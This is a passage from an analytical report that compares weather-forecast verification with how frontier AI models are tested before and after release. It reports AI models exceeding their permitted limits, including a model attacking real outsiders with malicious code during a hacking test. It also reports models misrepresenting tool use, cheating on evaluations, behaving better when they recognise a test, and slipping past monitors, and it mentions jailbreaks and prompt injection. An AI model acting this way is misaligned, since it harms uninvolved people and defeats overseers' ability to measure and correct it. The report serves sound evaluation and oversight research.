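| Wind speed | Within 5 knots | 80% |
| Temperature | Within 1°C | 70% |

A wind forecast can therefore miss one time in five and still be as accurate as the industry asks, while a catastrophic failure of the flight controls must not happen in a billion hours. The tolerances differ because a crew has time to respond to a wrong forecast. If the forecast crosswind was 10 knots and the actual one is 20, the tower tells the crew the measured wind before they land, and they carry enough fuel to go elsewhere. If flight-control software moves the elevator the wrong way near the ground, the crew has no time to respond.

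So the industry accepts statistical performance for advice but not for control, though the boundary between them is not always clear. An ACAS X instruction is formally advice, but pilots are expected to follow it within seconds. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly a collision-avoidance instruction itself. Pilots can also come to depend on good advice and stop checking it, as forecasters can with guidance.

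EASA's September 2026 paper draws a more useful line for the AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For example, a maintenance program that suggests which parts to inspect first needs little evidence if engineers still inspect every part on schedule, but a great deal if they skip the parts it ranks last.

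## Which parts of frontier AI deployment can be checked like forecasts?

EASA asks whether somebody fully checks a tool's output. For a frontier model, the answer depends on the task, because people use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. They can check some of this work in seconds, but there is some they can never check.

### How soon does anyone find out?

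Developers can check some AI work quickly and mechanically, much as a weather service scores its forecasts. They can run a program against tests, compare a factual answer with a reference answer, or check on 1 March whether a bill predicted to become law by then has done so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, reports a test on conversations in which users had caught earlier models making factual errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each one.

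Scoring can encourage guessing, just as a badly designed scoring rule encourages a forecaster to hedge. If a test counts only right answers, guessing can earn a point that answering "I don't know" can't. If each wrong answer also loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

Other results arrive slowly or require an expert's time. Medical advice is hard to check by its results because a patient may take months to recover and might have recovered anyway. Developers therefore use tests that grade the answer itself. On HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models serve clinicians, GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 51.9. But longer answers can score higher on this test, and GPT-5.5 wrote longer ones. After OpenAI adjusted for length, the scores were 51.8 and 48.1, which reduced the lead by about 30%. Neither pair of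 scores measures whether any patient did better. Research advice and legal work are just as slow to check. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal leads anywhere, and a badly worded clause may matter only if the parties go to court.

A third group of results may never be discovered. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the developer may have a record of the conversation but not of what the person did next. If a model hides its misbehaviour, the developer may not know there is anything to score.

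OpenAI's tests of its own monitoring show how hard it is to measure concealed misbehaviour. The company uses an AI monitor to read what its coding agents do inside the company and rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled level 3, the monitor gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. But OpenAI could test the monitor only on misbehaviour the company had already found. To imitate a kind nobody had thought of, it removed the description of one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases as level 3.

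One piece of work can belong to all three groups. A program may pass its tests today, prove hard to maintain next year, and contain a deliberate weakness that nobody ever finds. Passing the tests is only weak evidence that the program will be easy to maintain or that it has no deliberate weakness.

### Replaying real conversations

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of parallel running is to replay recent conversations through the new model before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

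1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, which no user sees.
3. A grading model labels each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool. An automated audit looks for new kinds.
4. The share of replies with each label becomes the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release.
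5. After release, the same grading model labels a sample of real replies, and staff compare the two rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

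The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. But a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

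Unlike a weather forecast, the replay has no observed outcome to be checked against. It stops after one reply, so nobody learns whether the advice worked or whether the user came to harm. The forecast is instead checked against a grading model's labels. Because the same model labels both the simulated and the real replies, its mistakes can cancel out. If it misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast will still look accurate. The same problem arises when a weather forecast is scored against an analysis made with the same model, which is why ECMWF also uses direct observations. OpenAI could similarly have people grade some of the real replies without seeing the grading model's labels.

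Unlike the weather, the inputs also depend partly on which model is in use. Each replayed conversation contains the old model's replies, and people may ask a better model for different things. The sample also leaves out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

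Agents are harder to replay because they act on other systems. Letting an unreleased model edit live files could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. In a test on its own staff's coding tasks, a third model was shown a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one. Initially, it mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original code, past tool responses and other help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

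OpenAI used this method before releasing its next major model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is useful evidence about relative rates. But a simulated response can be convincing and still differ from what the real system would have returned, and an agent's later actions depend on that response. Weather centres don't have this problem because a candidate model's output doesn't affect the next observation.

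### Limited release and government access

Developers also give a new model to a small group first. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave OpenAI feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI first allowed only restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra, then made it more widely available to its staff as a coding agent.

A limited release shows what happens when people act on the output, which a replay can't. Mistakes have real effects, so it is closer to a small clinical trial than to parallel running. The partners compare the new model with their experience of older ones, usually on different tasks. A weather centre would want both models' results for the same cases, and would want to know how the partners were chosen. If 200 partners were a random sample of customers and none had a serious failure, the rate among all customers could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.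 A developer could learn more by assigning the new model to randomly chosen users and comparing their results with everyone else's, as a hospital can do with alerts.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare described it as a licensing system in practice, partly because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. ECMWF's release candidate phase usually lasts about 30 days too, but its users receive all the new model's output during that time. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government compares the models with or what result would count as a failure.

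Tests of what an AI model can do have a further weakness, which is that the results depend on the tools and instructions testers give the model. Weather forecasting mostly lacks this problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such tests establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities. In its example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in its first published test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A government that relied on the first test would have badly underestimated the model.

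Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle assess misuse, provided that they are better than any attacker at getting dangerous help out of the model. That is hard to do, and harder still after release, when the testers' 30 days are over and attackers have unlimited time. Misuse is also harder to assess when models recognise that they are being tested. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this limited the value of its results.

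### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A model may behave well in 1,000 test conversations and still do something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Over a million independent conversations, the chance of at least one such case is 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks before anyone has seen the behaviour.

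A model's replies to the same request can vary. If a tester sends a request many times, the model may refuse 9,999 times and comply once, which gives the request a probability of one in 10,000, called its elicitation probability. The tester learns almost nothing from a single refusal, but can use this probability to measure how close the model came to complying. In this respect it resembles the size of a forecast error.

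Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let *p*ₙ be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−log *p*ₙ = *C* *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten riskiest requests in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a 100-year flood from a shorter record.

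Suppose the riskiest request in 100 works one time in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, and the formula implies that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

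*Invented figures. The last two rows are forecasts.*

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computing, most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, or of a telling keyword in it. Using 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very inaccurate. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

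The method depends on three assumptions:

- People will send the same kinds of request after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this changes, and attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.
- The ten riskiest requests already show the pattern that the rarer ones will follow.
- Testers can recognise the behaviour when it occurs. This is plausible for a recipe, but much less so for concealed sabotage.

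The deployments in these experiments were simulated and contained at most a few hundred thousand requests, while real services handle billions a day. Forecasts for the largest scales are therefore extrapolations, like forecasts of magnitude 7 earthquakes. They are still better than treating 1,000 refusals as proof of safety, and a developer could keep improving them after release by tracking the highest probabilities as real requests come in.

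### Who keeps the score?

For now, developers mostly score their own models, and they can change the method between reports. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the figure for the largest GPT-5.6 model at 8.6. Most of that drop probably came from the measurement rather than the model, because the same document forecasts about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5 and finds no significant change in harassment.

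OpenAI also used a looser standard of significance than ECMWF, whose scorecard marks differences at the 99.7% level. OpenAI counted a difference as significant at the 90% level and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

Government institutes are more independent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that outside tests give a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than developers may get on their own. But an institute that tests a model before release doesn't see the millions of conversations that follow.

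Outsiders can partly check such forecasts with public data. OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI had seen little reason to expect this to work, because people who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and because uses have changed since then. With errors of this size, an outsider could detect a large deterioration in an ordinary chatbot, but not a small one. WildChat includes no examples of agents doing tasks, so it is less useful for checking the systems that can do the most damage.

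*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to confidential information, including the inside of the model, company records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which is the best of current practice, for all frontier developers. The second relies less on the company's own statements, and the paper calls for the leading companies to reach it soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

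The proposal recommends that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, just as AIFS's record lapsed when its starting analysis changed. It also calls for new ways of paying auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. ECMWF's forecasts need less protection of this kind because national weather services can score them too.

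A second monitor would also help to estimate how much misbehaviour nobody has found. Suppose the company's monitor finds 12 cases in a sample of an agent's work, and an auditor's monitor finds eight in the same sample, including six that the company's monitor also found. The company's monitor therefore caught three-quarters of the auditor's cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, its 12 suggest a total of about 16, two more than the 14 that the monitors found between them. The estimate assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. If a model hides some of its actions well enough to evade both, the true total will be higher.

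Outsiders can learn about failures in real use from incident records, in which a developer describes cases of its models misbehaving. These records show what can go wrong but not how often, just as a list of the tornadoes Finley missed would not have shown how often his forecasts were wrong. Twenty cases in a million tasks would be a thousand times the rate of 20 in a billion, and either count would leave out failures the developer did not notice or publish.

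Incidents are most useful as a source of new tests. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. In that test, without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

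### Could developers lodge predictions and be scored on them?

AI developers could lodge forecasts of misbehaviour with an outside scorer before each release, as earthquake modellers do before earthquakes happen. OpenAI did part of this before releasing GPT-5.4. On 6 March 2026, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, along with the scoring rule and the period it would measure. It replaced the forecasts in April, after the release but before the team had looked at the results.

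The scoring rule was a logarithmic one. If *K* of *N* sampled replies misbehave and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true rate is 20 in 100,000 replies. Over that many replies, a forecast of 10 adds about 3.9 to the expected penalty, and a cautious forecast of 40 adds about 6.1. A developer therefore can't protect its score by exaggerating the risk.

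The baseline was a forecast that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, equivalent to "persistence" in weather forecasting. OpenAI's method did not beat it overall. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was no lower. The original forecasts from March did not beat the baseline either.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of them, the replay was closer than a baseline that always predicts no change. Large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about, but selecting them after the event biases the comparison against the baseline, just as scoring only record-breaking weather favours a model that forecasts too many records. Among the other nine behaviours, the replay was closer only three times. A fairer test would count how many of the large changes predicted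 by the replay happened.

OpenAI did not score its next round of forecasts, which it published for GPT-5.5 in April. It said in July that it had changed its method too much to check them fairly, and that it would prioritize such checks in future. A weather service would avoid this problem by running the old procedure until it had scored the last forecasts made with it.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes that a regulator do the scoring. A developer would predict how its model will do on tests the developer has not been allowed to run, and the regulator would compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. Chan suggests judging developers against a baseline set by independent experts who know only basic facts about the model.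 Chan also raises the objection that a developer unsure of its tests could simply run more of them.

*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a forum post from 2023, proposed an earlier and far stricter test. Developers would have had to predict, without running the model, the probabilities it gives to the next word. The test was intended so that only people who understood how the model works could pass, so it required more than the strong claim does. OpenAI's forecasts come from running the model, so accurate ones are evidence about its record but not about anyone's understanding of it.

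Commenters pointed out that a developer could cheat by training a model to be simple and predictable unless it received a secret phrase. They added that a model faking good behavior would match the predictions until it had a reason to stop. The post's author, who no longer believed that models would deceive their developers in this way, withdrew support for the proposal in 2024.

A workable version for common misbehaviour could be much more modest:

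1. Before release, the developer lodges an expected rate for each behaviour with an outside scorer, together with the grading model and the rules for choosing a sample.
2. A few weeks after release, the scorer draws the sample from real, privacy-protected conversations, and people check some of the labels.
3. The scorer publishes the result for each behaviour separately, compared with the forecast of no change.

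It matters that results are reported separately for each behaviour, because an error of the same proportion receives a hundredth of the penalty when the behaviour is a hundred times rarer. An average could hide a bad forecast of sexual content involving children among good forecasts of common, milder faults.

Each release would provide plenty of data. At a rate of 8.6 in 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 60 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. Judging how well the developer forecasts would take much longer. A fault in the simulation can affect many of the 20 forecasts at once, so they are not independent tests, and OpenAI made only four of these releases in about eight months.

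The score would also reward accurate forecasts rather than safety. A developer that forecast 500 harassing replies in 100,000, and whose model then produced exactly 500, would score very well, so a regulator would also need to limit the rate itself. The scheme wouldn't cover the worst failures either. OpenAI says that its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A scorer could instead ask a developer for the probability of at least one serious incident in each three-month period, but five years would yield only 20 outcomes, and those would reflect only the incidents that somebody noticed.

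## What changes when the system can recognise a test?

After a model is released, its developer can compare predicted misbehaviour with what happens in real conversations. But anyone approving the model beforehand has to assume that its behaviour in trials is representative of its behaviour in use. Weather services rarely need to state this assumption, because a weather model cannot detect whether it is in a parallel run or daily operation.

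The assumption can fail for a frontier model because the model recognises the test or has trained on the questions, because attackers look for inputs that no tester tried, or because the developer replaces the model before it has much of a record.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A model "recognises" a test, in the sense used here, if something in the input leads it to treat the case as a test. This implies nothing about consciousness. Suppose a model misbehaves at a steady rate in cases it treats as real, and never in cases it treats as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, and mistakes a share *b* of real cases for tests, then

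misbehaviour rate in use / misbehaviour rate in tests = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it isn't being tested, recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 1% of real cases for tests would misbehave about ten times as often in use as in testing.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test.

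For the institute's study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such behaviour is. Each scenario gives the model a cybersecurity challenge and a chance to attack someone who is not part of it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

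| Model | Developer | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
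| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Tests before release had given little sign of the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described the two models' behaviour in its alignment tests as roughly comparable. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as people intend, including keeping to the limits they set. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because most of Opus 4.8's runs hit a length limit and ended early.

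The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. But their reasoning mentioned that the task might be an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have attacked less because training had made them less willing to attack outsiders, or because they recognised the test. Both would produce the same score, but only the first would protect anyone in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

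Test recognition probably does not explain all of the improvement. Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of its 300 runs. If it attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it took a scenario for real, it must have recognised more than 99% of the runs as tests. If it recognised 90%, its attack rate in the remaining runs would be about 3%, ten times the published figure but far below Mythos 5's 60%. However, a single attack is little evidence, and nobody knows what share of the runs the model recognised, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

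GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where those obstacles are smaller.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses from its tools were fabricated, which was true. It may have attacked more readily because the targets were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because models can mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 described the real people it targeted in July as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it treated signs that a programmer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the programmer was not real.

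Questioning a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for watching it work. In a simulated replay of the incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added as many as 16 statements to Mythos 5's notes indicating that the programmer was a real person outside the exercise. With several of these statements, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which a test made up only of questions would have missed.

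### How well can models tell tests from real use?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell which of 746 records came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best. If the models answered honestly, which nobody has been able to check, these scores are probably an upper limit on how well they would recognise a test unprompted.

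A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and a later study in which models' behaviour was only slightly affected when their reasoning mentioned being tested. These results are evidence against assuming that every good score comes from a model behaving well because it is being tested. They leave the question open for newer models doing long tasks, where Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which noticed an alignment test generally did not attack.

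Some evaluators have withheld a verdict because the system appeared to recognise the test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of Apollo Research's examination of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

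### Test questions that leak into training

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, was for a time the standard test of whether a model could repair software. Each problem came from a public project, and the project's own tests checked the repair. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

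A small leak can matter more than a real difference between models. If a model can solve 60% of new problems, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it will score

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70

A rival that solves 65% of new problems and has memorised none will appear to be worse.

Nobody can train a weather model on tomorrow's weather, and a weather service that tests a model on past years can keep those years out of the training data. A frontier AI developer will find it harder to keep test questions out, because it trains on text from much of the public internet. People copy and discuss test questions there, so deleting the original page leaves the copies in place.

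Models can also inflate their scores by cheating during the test. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

### People who search for the weak point

People who want to misuse an AI model look for its weaknesses and can share what they find, whereas a forecasting model's weaknesses have no effect on where storms form.

Suppose an odd phrasing gets past a model's safeguards and turns up by chance in one of every 100 million ordinary requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, it would appear about once every ten days. If somebody then publishes the phrasing and 1,000 people each use it twice a day, the rate rises 20,000-fold, even though the model hasn't changed and its record on ordinary requests was accurate.

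Attackers can now automate the search for such phrasings. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. It generates "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests.

Developers therefore test resistance to attack separately from ordinary performance. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A good result shows that the testers' attacks mostly failed. Developers can't convert it into a failure rate for the coming year, because future attacks won't be a random sample of the ones already tried. The result also didn't predict what Mythos 5 would do without an attacker, as the July incident showed.

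### Models that are replaced before the record is long

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released Mythos 5.1 by early September. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company did not submit the new version to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute published its study of the July incident on 23 October, by which time the model involved already had a successor.

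Replacing models quickly does little to stop developers measuring common faults, since a popular chatbot produces enough conversations in a few days. It makes it harder to measure outcomes that take longer to appear than the model stays in service. If a weakness in a program usually takes a year to surface, developers who replace a model after three months will never have a useful record of such weaknesses while people still rely on that model.

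An older version's record is a doubtful guide to how a new version will behave. In the institute's scenarios, the attack rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but rose from 0% to 7% and then to 32% across three successive OpenAI models. Even if test recognition distorts some of these figures, the changes are far larger than those between versions of a weather model.

People also change what they use a model for. A company that had an assistant suggest edits last year may let the next version make them unsupervised, and a good record on suggestions does not show that unsupervised edits will be reliable.

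### How far can testers restore a fair sample?

Tests drawn from real use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues report that when OpenAI replayed real conversations through unreleased models, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models.

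This largely restores the assumption for common faults in ordinary chat. It does much less for dangerous situations, which are rare in a random sample, or for attacks not yet invented. Replayed conversations also keep traces of the original model. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the original model's identity still affected how test-like the conversations seemed.

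Testers have to imitate situations that are too rare or risky to sample. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports test records that the models examined could not reliably distinguish from real use. Newer models may be better at this.

Asking questions about future events solves the leakage problem almost completely, because the answers do not yet exist. For example, a tester can ask how many patients hospitals will admit with flu next week, as the epidemic challenges do. New questions may be easier or harder than old ones, so the tester should give the same set to the old and new models. But a model can still recognise such a question as a test. The method also works much better for testing predictions than for testing conduct, since no future event will reveal whether a model would deceive its user.

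Monitoring after release doesn't need a fair sample, because it observes actual use. It can also cover attackers and new uses, but only after they appear, and only if the monitor detects them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search can miss something, even in a company's own test records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth case, from January, was found only in August, in records that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

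A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one case Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in each of six models. Such signs can reveal recognition that the model never puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that they suggested Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the records from its main behavioural tests.

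A further experiment checks whether recognition affects behaviour. Let *h* be the list of internal numbers at one stage of the model's computation. Researchers average *h* over test prompts, subtract its average over real ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction, *v*. They then run the test again with that component removed:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

If the model now misbehaves more, its good score may have depended on recognising the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing such a direction changed behaviour relevant to safety.

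The most direct way to deal with a model recognising a test is to remove the internal direction that seems to represent that recognition. This requires some understanding of how the model works, which, under the strong claim, an approver doesn't need. That understanding is still crude. The direction may reflect the style of test prompts instead of recognition, removing it may disturb something else, and the model may represent the same information in other ways. Outside evaluators usually can't try this method on closed models, because they can send requests but can't see or change the model's internal numbers.
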